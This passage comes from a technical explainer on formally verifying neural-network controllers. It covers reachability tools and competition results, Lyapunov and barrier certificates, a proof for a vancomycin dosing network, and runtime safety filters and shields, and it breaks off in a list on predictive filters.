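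Zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit curved sets poorly. If a car's heading is uncertain and it drives straight ahead for a while, its possible positions form an arc, and a zonotope has to cover that arc with a flat-sided shape. A polynomial zonotope can fit the curve more closely because it also allows squares and products of the ξ's. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Sasaki and colleagues note that many operations on them take polynomial time.

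*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients must be either −1 or 1 and linear equations connect the coefficients. These two-valued coefficients work like the 0-or-1 variables of mixed-integer programming, so the computed set is exact, but each one can double the number of cases. The user therefore limits their number, and the method relaxes the remaining ReLUs, using the area between the lines that bound each ReLU to decide which neurons to treat exactly.

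A Taylor model describes each state variable by a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. It is especially useful in step 2 of the loop, where the program must solve the plant's differential equation for a set of starting states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) gives the standard procedure. Suppose x changes at the rate −x, starting from some x₀ in [−1, 1], and we want to bound it for 0.1 seconds. Substituting a guess for x into the equation and integrating gives a better guess. If the first guess is the constant x₀, the second is x₀(1 − t) and the third is x₀(1 − t + t²/2).

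To bound the error of this last polynomial, the program assumes that the true solution lies within E of it and integrates once more. The result lies within 0.1³/6 + 0.1E of the polynomial. If this new bound is no more than E, the assumption was correct. E = 0.0001 fails because the new bound is about 0.00018, so the program tries a larger value. E = 0.0002 gives about 0.00019 and passes.

The polynomial keeps x₀ as a variable, so it still shows how each later state depends on the starting state. However, the number of possible terms rises steeply with the number of variables and the degree. Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and, optionally, products of time with those terms. This gives every calculation a fixed size, which suits a graphics processor. They apply the method to robots that push objects and to quadrotors, in tests with up to 72 dimensions.

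### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous systems and systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Its category for neural-network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. The organizers call it a friendly competition and don't rank the entrants, but they run every tool on the same server. These are some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report, in seconds:

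| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps its distance for 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple car reaches a goal within 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor settles at a set height | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 s | Not proved | No result listed | Not proved |

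The fourth tool, immrax, verified the cruise-control benchmark in 0.12 seconds. It treats the network as responding continuously instead of once every 0.1 seconds, so it solved a slightly different problem.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and six of them, the positions and velocities, start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach had to divide this starting set into 1,024 pieces, which accounts for much of its running time. JuliaReach, which combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network, succeeded only when the six ranges were a hundredth as wide. The smaller set has a trillionth of the original volume, so the proof covers almost none of the states the engineer cares about. Simulations suggest that the controller behaves correctly from anywhere in the original set.

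A single run that breaks the limit is enough for a refutation. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the limit, it repeats that run with sets, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. Three tools refuted the airplane benchmark this way. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods.

Whether a controller is refuted also depends on how strict its specification is. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" fails and the one labelled "less robust" passes, but the organizers require the first to stay between −1.5 and 1.5 and allow the second to range from −1.7 to 2.

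#### A collision-avoidance system in closed loop

VerticalCAS is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the benchmark, another aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's own aircraft, which is descending towards it. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

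The specification covers every acceleration with which the pilot might follow an advisory. Some tools can't handle that range of choices efficiently, so the organizers allow two fixed strategies. One always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under the second strategy, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the limit holds for one of the four starting climb rates, −19.5 feet per second, and fails for the other three, −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5. With the middle acceleration, −22.5 is also safe. Neither strategy covers a pilot who responds differently from one second to the next.

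At the fastest descent rates, the specification cannot be met from some starting states, whatever the networks advise. The strongest upward acceleration that any advisory permits is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot applies it from the first second, an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the other and descends at 28.5 feet per second is less than 98 feet above it two seconds later. At 25.5 feet per second, the same calculation gives 99.5 feet from the closest starting position. The result for a descent at 22.5 feet per second is more informative because the outcome depends on how the pilot follows the advice.

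#### Where the tools fail

No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, although its plant is linear and its network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft's speed may be at most 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance from its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting set probably contributes too. At its nearest corner, 99 metres from the target, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so even a small overestimate of the reachable speeds exceeds the limit. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit once the range of starting speeds was halved, which leaves a much wider margin.

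In the CartPole benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and issues a new command every 0.02 seconds. The specification covers 10 seconds, or 500 rounds of the loop, compared with 50 for cruise control. CORA was the only tool that proved it, and only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

In a benchmark with a single pendulum, the result depended on whether the controller was modelled as updating at intervals or continuously. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the pendulum has to be within a given range of angles. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for the specified controller, which updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax modelled the feedback as continuous and found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the range too late.

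The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, including NNV, which did not return in 2026. The verdicts of the other four hardly changed in 2026, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

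### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how easy they are to bound. For x in [0, 1], a network might compute −0.5x with one neuron of weight −0.5, or as 10·ReLU(x) − 10.5·ReLU(x). Interval propagation bounds the first between −0.5 and 0, which is the true range, and the second between −10.5 and 10. Ordinary training evaluates the network only at individual points, where the two give the same output, so it does not favour the first.

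Set-based training gives it one. Instead of a single state, the program passes a small set of states around it through the network, using the same kind of calculation as a verifier. It then adjusts the weights according to the whole output set. A simple version minimizes

task loss + κ × width of the output set

where the task loss measures how badly the controller does its job and κ sets how much the width matters. With boxes as the sets, this is interval-based training. The bounds are built from additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so the program can compute how each weight affects the width, just as it does for the task loss. A large κ has a cost, because the easiest way to make the output set narrow is to respond less to the input, and a controller that hardly responds may steer badly.

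The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP compares two controllers for the same robot. The robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds. Both controllers are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the "standard" controller, and set-based training produced the "robust" one.

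| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA is about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the other, while CROWN-Reach is only six times faster. CORA's developers also work on set-based training, so their tool may suit networks trained that way especially well. Still, every tool did better on the robust controller, including those from other groups. The comparison covers one pair of networks on one task, which is too little to predict the gain elsewhere.

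Training can also take the plant into account. Shen and Chou penalize the size of the closed loop's reachable set, which discourages a wide range of controller outputs only where it leads to a wide range of outcomes. They begin with short periods and small uncertainties and increase both during training. A controller trained in any of these ways still needs a proof afterwards, because a low penalty on the training states doesn't establish a limit over all states.

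### Working backwards from the forbidden states

The analysis can also run backward from the forbidden set to the states that lead into it. If none of those states is a permitted starting state, the system is safe for the period analyzed.

With disturbances, there are two backward sets to distinguish. Suppose x' = 0.5x + ε, where ε can be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, and the target band runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A state between 1.1 and 1.7 may enter the band at the next step, depending on ε. Only a state between 1.3 and 1.5 must enter it whatever ε is. If the band is forbidden, the engineer needs the "may" set, and an over-approximation of it is sound. If the band is a goal, the engineer needs the "must" set, and an approximation may contain only states from the true set, since any extra state might miss the goal.

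A network is hard to run backwards because many inputs can give the same output. If a ReLU outputs zero, for example, its input could have been zero or any negative number. Tools therefore search the whole region in which the controller operates, which is so large that their bounds are loose. To tighten the bounds, Akinwande and colleagues' program computes a box that contains the backward set, restricts the search to that box, recomputes all the bounds, and repeats until the box stops shrinking much. Earlier work did this for linear plants, and they extended it to nonlinear ones. In a six-variable problem about the orientation of a rigid body, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the box from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP.

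For goals, they find a smaller box inside the backward set. One of their methods samples states, keeps those that forward analysis shows will reach the target, and fits a box inside the region they span. The states between the samples might not reach the target, so the program runs a forward analysis of the whole box before accepting it.

FaBRIC, the combined strategy, runs forward from the starting states for most of the period and backward from the target for the rest. To prove that the system avoids the target, it must show that the forward sets contain no forbidden states and that the last forward set doesn't touch the backward sets. This skips the final forward steps, where the set is often largest. On a 50-step problem with a simple car, using three backward steps cut the time for the medium-sized network from 1,158 seconds to about 260.

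That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a single forward analysis can prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the forbidden states, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. Adding the times of the two runs reduces the gain from more than four times to a little over two. On the six-variable problem, the two runs together took longer than forward analysis alone, and on an easy four-variable problem they took several times as long.

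Zhang and Xu compute exact backward sets for systems in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, represent both the controller and the plant. They store the possible pairs of first and later states in one hybrid zonotope. Restricting the later state to the target then gives the backward set, so they don't have to invert the network separately. The result is exact only for the network model of the plant.

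### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces a moving set with a number for every state. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the forbidden set, counted as negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system can reach between time t and the end of the period under the worst disturbances. A state is safe if its value is positive. At the end of the period V equals l, and the program works backwards in steps of length δ:

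V(x, t) = min( l(x), lowest V(x', t + δ) over all disturbances )

where x' is the next state. As δ shrinks, this rule becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type. The classical version also chooses the best possible command at each state. To verify a given controller, the engineer uses that controller's command instead.

Programs usually solve the equation on a grid of states. The safe region can then have any shape the grid can resolve, without a box or zonotope around it, so there is no wrapping effect. The grid introduces approximation error between neighbouring points, which a strict proof must also bound.

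Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to controllers that have only an estimate of their state. In one case, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measure the network's errors on simulated runway images and assume that future errors stay within a bound, rather than analyzing the network itself. With a bound that covers up to 99.68% of the measured errors, the aircraft is safe from its starting state. If the bound is widened to cover 99.7%, the original formula fails, but other settings of its two parameters still work.

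In another case, a lunar rover uses a neural network to steer around obstacles. α,β-CROWN bounds the network's command at each point of the grid, allowing for error in the rover's estimate of its position. The Hamilton-Jacobi program then uses the worst command within that range. This discards the exact relation between state and command, as the interval method did in the first example, but only within the small region around each grid point, because the grid in effect splits the state space into a hundred million pieces. Computing the network bounds took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took 20 seconds.

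They also tried random testing on the controller that the network had learned to imitate. Even with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state, testing missed many unsafe states that the analysis identified.

Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV on a simpler version with one obstacle. The set of dangerous states that NNV computed was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV's procedure reduced the set to a box after every step, so the growing gap mainly reflects the wrapping effect. The comparison doesn't show how a tool that carries zonotopes or Taylor models from step to step would have performed.

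The grid loses its advantage as the number of state variables rises. At 100 points per variable, it needs a million points for the rover's three variables and would need 10²⁴ for the ARCH-COMP quadrotor's 12.

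## Proving a limit for all future time

A proof that the cruise controller keeps its distance for 5 seconds does not cover the sixth second, and analyzing more steps only extends the proof to a later time limit. A guarantee without a time limit requires a condition on a single step that, if it holds for every state in some region, also covers all later steps. Engineers call a function or region that supplies such a condition a certificate.

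### Invariant sets

Write g(x) for the state that follows x when the controller and plant act together for one step. A set S is invariant if

g(x) is in S for every x in S

Suppose every step from a state in S ends in S. If the system starts in S, it is still in S after the first step, so it is also in S after the second, and so on. If S contains no forbidden states, the limit holds forever. The engineer has to check only one step, but must check it from every state in S.

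The plant x' = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x gives x' = 0.5x. If |x| ≤ 1, then |x'| ≤ 0.5, so a system that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. Even plain intervals can prove this if [−1, 1] is split in half. For x in [0, 1], the command lies in [−0.5, 0], so x' lies in [−0.5, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], x' lies in [−1, 0.5]. Both results are inside [−1, 1], so two pieces are enough to prove the limit for all time. Following the same system with intervals for ten steps took 58 pieces to reach the same bound, because the looseness compounded from step to step, which can't happen when the analysis covers only one step.

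Finding the invariant set S is difficult because an engineer has to propose it before checking it, whereas forward analysis computes its sets from the starting states. Engineers usually describe S with a Lyapunov or barrier function.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like an energy, and this number falls at every step until the system reaches a target state x*. In discrete time, the conditions on an invariant set S that contains x* are:

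- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

For x' = 0.5x, the function V = x² satisfies these conditions with κ = 0.75. The next value of V is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step and to about a millionth of its starting value after ten steps.

A Lyapunov function also provides invariant sets. If V decreases over time everywhere in the set where V(x) < ρ, a state that starts in that set stays in it, because leaving would require V to increase. With V = x² and ρ = 1, the set is the interval from −1 to 1.

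If a neural network approximates the formula −0.5x to within 0.02, the next value of V = |x| is at most 0.5V + 0.02, which doesn't prove that the state settles at zero. Li and colleagues show that if the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)V + d, the set where V ≤ ρ is invariant as long as ρ is at least d/κ. Here d/κ = 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so once the system is inside the band |x| ≤ 0.04, it never leaves, and the same holds for any wider band. They state the result for outside disturbances such as wind, but it also covers errors in the plant model if the engineer can bound them.

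### Barrier functions

Some systems have no target state to settle at. A car in traffic, for example, only has to avoid the states in which it hits something. A barrier function h is negative for every forbidden state, and in discrete time it must satisfy

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of h may fall, but only by a fixed fraction of what is left, so it never drops below zero. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that h changes at a rate of at least −αh.

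For the cruise controller, the obvious choice is h = gap. But if the gap has shrunk to zero and the cars are still closing, no brakes can stop the ego car instantly, so h becomes negative whatever the controller commands. A better choice is

h = 2b × gap − v²

where v is the closing speed and b the strongest braking available. If the car ahead holds its speed and the ego car brakes fully, the gap shrinks at rate v while v falls at rate b. The value of h then changes at rate −2bv + 2vb = 0, so full braking always stops it from falling. The states where h is at least zero are those from which an emergency stop avoids the collision.

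A limited actuator can make a certificate impossible. Suppose the next state is x' = 2x + u and the command u must lie between −1 and 1. From x = 1.1, the best command, −1, leads to 1.2, then to 1.4, and the state keeps growing. No controller, however well trained, can prevent this, so no invariant set can extend beyond [−1, 1]. The engineer needs a stronger actuator or a proof that the system never starts outside that range.

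A verifier can test for this problem before anyone trains a controller. A control barrier function requires only that, in each state, at least one permitted command satisfies the condition. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the best one is at a corner of the permitted range, so Li and colleagues have α,β-CROWN check only the corners. For the car, these are full braking and full acceleration. A successful check proves that a safe command exists in each state, as a run-time filter requires. To prove that a particular network is safe, the engineer must check the command the network outputs.

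### Fitting the region into a box

Tools such as α,β-CROWN analyze boxes of states, and a box is often not invariant even when the system is stable. Consider two state variables with

p' = 1.2q and q' = −0.5p

The function V = p² + 2q² falls by at least 28% at each step. But the box where p and q both lie between −1 and 1 is not invariant, because the corner (1, 1) moves to (1.2, −0.5).

Li and colleagues deal with this by using a condition that α,β-CROWN can check over the whole box B:

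V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B

The first alternative exempts states outside the region to be certified. If every x in B satisfies the condition, the part of B where V is below ρ is invariant, and the system settles at the target from any starting point in it. In the example, the condition holds with ρ = 1.38, and the certified region covers just over 70% of the box.

The certified region is smaller than it could be. The rectangle with |p| ≤ 1 and |q| ≤ 5/6 is also invariant and covers 83% of the box, but this V describes a different shape. The loss can be much greater with more variables. If V is a plain sum of squares, the certified region is a ball, and the largest ball that fits in a box with equal sides fills 52% of it in three dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. Using a neural network for V can reduce this loss, since its level sets can follow the true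 region more closely. But the verifier then has to bound the plant and two networks, and V appears in the condition twice.

In continuous time, the condition involves the gradient of V, so α,β-CROWN adds the gradient calculation to the function it analyzes and bounds both together. V and its rate of change also both approach zero near the target, so even slightly loose bounds can make the proof fail. The proof therefore usually leaves out a small set around the target, where V is below some c₁. The verifier proves that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂, and that the system cannot leave through the sides of the box. The system then enters the small set in finite time and stays there, although the proof doesn't show that it reaches the target itself.

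### Training a controller and its certificate together

Engineers can choose V or h by hand for simple plants. For a learned controller, they usually train the certificate as well:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
2. Ask a verifier for a state in the region that breaks the condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that there is none, stop.

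This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Suppose that training on the two-variable system first produces V = p² + q². The verifier might return the state (0, 1), from which V rises from 1 to 1.44. Retraining with this state added to the data gives q more weight, and the new function, p² + 2q², passes verification.

The counterexample ruled out only the first choice of V. The system is stable, since both variables shrink to 60% of their size every two steps. When a counterexample from a reachability tool repeats a simulated run, however, it shows that the controller breaks its limit.

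*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) trains one network as the controller and another as the barrier function, then formally verifies the barrier function. FOSSIL, a tool that Abate and colleagues published in 2021, uses neural networks to construct both Lyapunov functions and barrier functions. Its 2024 successor, Fossil 2.0, covers control as well as verification and also follows the counterexample-guided procedure. Li and colleagues list Fossil 2.0 among the methods that pass their conditions to an SMT solver, and they expect these methods to scale poorly.

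Some researchers criticize CEGIS because it often needs a specially designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify even if they satisfy the condition. Certified training addresses this by using the verifier's bounds during training, much as set-based training does for a controller alone. The program divides the region into boxes and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds in each. It penalizes negative bounds, and if training can't make a bound positive, it splits that box and continues. Engineers can still add counterexamples to the data. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one from CEGIS.

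If the verifier succeeds, the limit holds from every state in the certified region for as long as the system runs. The proof applies to the plant model and to the disturbances included in the condition, and it does not cover starting states outside the region. If the verifier runs out of time, the certificate may be valid but the bounds too loose, the certificate may be wrong although another would work, or the controller may be unsafe. A counterexample rules out the first possibility but does not show which of the other two is true.

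### Results with up to six state variables

The verification competition VNN-COMP has two benchmarks for learned certificates. One, cersyve, comes from Yujie Yang and colleagues, who train a network to approximate the value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This avoids storing a value for every grid point, but the engineer must then prove that the approximation is a valid certificate. The verification tool must show that every state in the certified region respects the original constraint and that the region is invariant.

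According to Kaulen and colleagues, cersyve contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has a certificate from initial training and a fine-tuned version. Each combined network, which includes the plant and the controller, has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The 2025 competition scored twelve instances:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 |
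| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 |

CORA also gave one answer that the organizers counted as wrong, and the penalty was larger than the points it earned for its eleven correct answers. The instances split evenly between proofs and refutations, as expected if the fine-tuned certificates are valid and the initial ones are not. Refuting a bad certificate was clearly easier than proving a good one. Four tools, including SobolBox, which only samples and optimizes, found all six violations, but only two tools completed all six proofs. At least for the best tool, these problems don't need long computations. Ladner and colleagues report that the time limits for the twelve instances in the 2026 competition add up to about 18 minutes.

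The other benchmark, LSNC, tests whether tools can prove that a planar quadrotor with a neural controller is stable. The system has six state variables and a network with only 275 parameters. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so a full certificate would require a series of rings that together fill the region. The 2026 edition has 80 instances and allows an average of 27 seconds for each. The plant is itself a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations so that tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore covers the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

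Six variables is few compared with the 12 of the full quadrotor in ARCH-COMP. The condition has to hold everywhere in the region, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Tools limit this growth by splitting selectively. For example, α,β-CROWN can estimate which variable contributes most to the looseness of a bound and split only that one. A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes the parts of a box that cannot contain a violation. Its developers report in the competition paper that this can reduce both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions. These savings don't remove the exponential growth. Another approach is to find a condition that involves only a few of the variables and prove by hand that it is enough.

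### A dosing controller with a proof in two parts

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) take this approach with a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. They set out to prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the network gives. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, while too little may not cure the infection.

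The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours it reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. Its training data came from simulations of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a hand-written rule set the doses.

The model of the patient treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

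C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (Vd·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it removes it, and Vd the volume through which the drug spreads. The contribution of each dose rises to a peak and then declines, and the contributions of successive doses add up.

Suppose that kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and Vd is 50 litres. A dose of 1,000 mg then peaks after about 2.6 hours and adds 15.5 mg/L. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the present concentration is c, a dose is safe if

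dose ≤ 64.6 × (20 − c)

in milligrams. At c = 8 mg/L, the network may give up to 775 mg. The exponentials have become a constant, and what remains is a linear condition on one input and one output, which a network verifier can check. The other four inputs can take any value in their permitted ranges.

We can prove that this condition is enough by induction over the doses. At the time of a dose, the concentration c is at most C_safe. The new dose adds at most C_safe − c, even at its peak. The concentration from earlier doses only declines from then on, because they have all passed their peaks. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The argument requires the time between doses to be at least the time to the peak. If the second dose came after one hour, the network would receive a low concentration reading while much of the first dose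 was still on its way into the blood.

An engineer writes the condition on the network once, in a specification language called Vehicle, which translates it for two programs. Marabou, a network verifier, checks that the network satisfies the condition. Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof, takes the condition as an assumption and checks the induction. The Rocq proof works for any function that satisfies the condition, so an engineer who retrains the network only has to repeat the Marabou check. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* divides the work in a similar way, but starts from a set of commands that another proof has shown to be safe.

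The exponentials are generally irrational, so Marabou uses numbers slightly above and below them, and Rocq has to confirm that these bounds are correct. At exactly C_safe, the condition allows no dose, but the version Marabou can handle requires every dose to be positive. Sirman and colleagues therefore add a separate rule for concentrations above 99% of the limit, where the dose must be below a tiny threshold and is treated as zero.

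#### What the proof assumes about the patient

The permitted patients are 18 to 89 years old and weigh 50 to 100 kg, with limits on temperature and white cell count. The Rocq theorem allows for different values of kₐ, kₑ and Vd, but Marabou must be given specific numbers, so a patient with different constants requires a new check. The training simulations adjust Vd for age and weight, but the verified condition can't, because it would no longer be linear.

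The constants also have to stay the same during treatment, which is a questionable assumption for a drug that can harm the organ that removes it. If the patient's kidneys in the example slow down and kₑ falls to 0.05 per hour, the permitted dose of 775 mg would raise the concentration from 8 to about 20.1 mg/L, just over the limit. Checking each dose against a range of values for kₑ would protect against this, but the permitted doses would be smaller.

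The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. For severe infections, hospitals normally infuse vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. Infusion produces a different concentration curve. Sirman and colleagues expect their method to work for any drug taken by mouth, since only the constants would change. They chose the single-volume model for simplicity, but more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments.

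The formal theorem also leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. This starting level affects the first dose, but the theorem bounds only the total from doses given after the start. The omission makes no difference for a patient who starts with none. For others, the same induction should work with the starting amount included, since that amount only declines.

Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the whole guarantee. The proof covers only overdosing, so a network that prescribed almost nothing would also pass. Sirman and colleagues have not evaluated how well their network treats an infection.

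## Enforcing limits while the system runs

Verifiers often run out of time on large networks, and a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once the engineer retrains the network. The engineer can instead leave the network unverified and put a safety filter between it and the plant. This still gives a guarantee before the system runs, because the engineer proves that the filter's output will be safe whatever the network outputs.

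Take the plant x' = x + u again, this time with the limit x ≤ 1. The barrier function b(x) = 1 − x is negative exactly where x breaks the limit. If b may lose at most half its value in one step, then 1 − (x + u) ≥ 0.5(1 − x), which simplifies to

u ≤ 0.5(1 − x)

At x = 0.6, the largest permitted action is 0.2. If the network proposes 0.5, which would take the state to 1.1, the filter cuts the action to 0.2 and the state moves to 0.8. If the network keeps proposing 0.5, the next two actions are 0.1 and 0.05, and the state approaches 1 without reaching it. The filter would have left a proposal of 0.1 at x = 0.6 unchanged. The proof holds for any network, since every action that satisfies the rule keeps b at or above zero.

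### The nearest safe action

When a command has several components, many different actions may be safe. A barrier-function filter chooses the one closest to the proposal, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write as an optimization problem:

minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to b(next state) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

Here α is a function that sets how fast b may fall. In the example, α(b) = 0.5b. In continuous time, if the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the condition has the form a·u ≥ c, where a and c depend on the present state. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type that standard solvers handle quickly. With only one such condition and no other limits on the command, the filter doesn't need a solver, because the answer has a closed form, as *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*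 (2026) shows. If the proposal violates the condition, the filter outputs

u = u_proposed + a · (c − a·u_proposed) / ‖a‖²

Suppose a robot may approach a wall to its east at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the network outputs a velocity command of 0.5 m/s east and 0.3 m/s north. The filter reduces the eastward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the northward speed unchanged.

A group of robots needs one condition for every pair, so three robots need 3 conditions and twenty need 190. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that a joint filter took 0.3 milliseconds per step with three robots and 16.9 milliseconds with twenty. The time for twenty robots is a third of the control period, and it excludes the time needed to collect every robot's position and proposed action.

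### Acting before it is too late

In the one-variable example, the filter can always choose u = 0, which keeps the state where it is, but a moving car cannot stop instantly. At 20 m/s, with brakes that can decelerate it at 5 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the filter first intervenes 30 metres from a stationary obstacle, no permitted command is safe, so its optimization problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

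A filter that only checks whether the next step ends in a collision intervenes too late. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it would let the car drive at full speed until the obstacle was about 2 metres away. The cruise controller's barrier function, 2b × gap − v², where b is the braking limit, avoids this problem because at full speed it reaches zero at 40 metres, while the car can still stop. But finding such a function is difficult for most nonlinear plants. Shields, predictive filters and the Simplex design are other ways to decide when to intervene.

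### Shields

A shield is a filter that a program computes from a finite model of the plant and a rule in temporal logic. This logic describes sequences of events using operators such as "always" and "next", so it can express rules about timing as well as limits on single states. An example in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) forbids the controller from choosing a given action three times in a row.

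In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for three seconds.

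The program turns the rule and the model into a game. In each round, the environment picks the flows, within their ranges, and the controller picks the valve setting. The program first marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks any state in which every valve setting could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. From each remaining state, at least one valve setting is certain to keep the system among the remaining states, so these states form an invariant set. The shield allows exactly the valve settings that are certain to keep the system in that set.

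For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. Solving the game produces this limit automatically from the capacity, the flow rates and the three-second rule.

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. If it acts before, it gives the learner a list of safe actions, much as a grammar can restrict which words a language model can produce next. If it acts after, it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the learner ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

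Computing the shield took about two seconds or less in the experiments for which Alshiekh and colleagues report times. The time depends on the finite model and the rule, not on the size of the network. For the Atari game Seaquest, they shielded a deep network that steers a submarine using screen images, and the submarine always surfaced before its oxygen ran out. The shield's inputs, such as depth and remaining oxygen, came from the simulator, but a real submarine would need sensors to measure them.

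Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. If 3 litres a second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres might make it overflow. A coarser model also makes the shield more restrictive, since the shield must block any action that could fail in the model, even if it could never fail in reality.

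### Predictive filters

A predictive filter doesn't compute the whole set of safe states in advance. At each step, it allows an action only if a safe fallback plan would still exist afterwards. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describe the procedure:

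1. Search for a plan that starts with the proposed action, stays within all limits for a fixed number of steps, and ends in a terminal set. This is a set of states, often small, in which a simple proved controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
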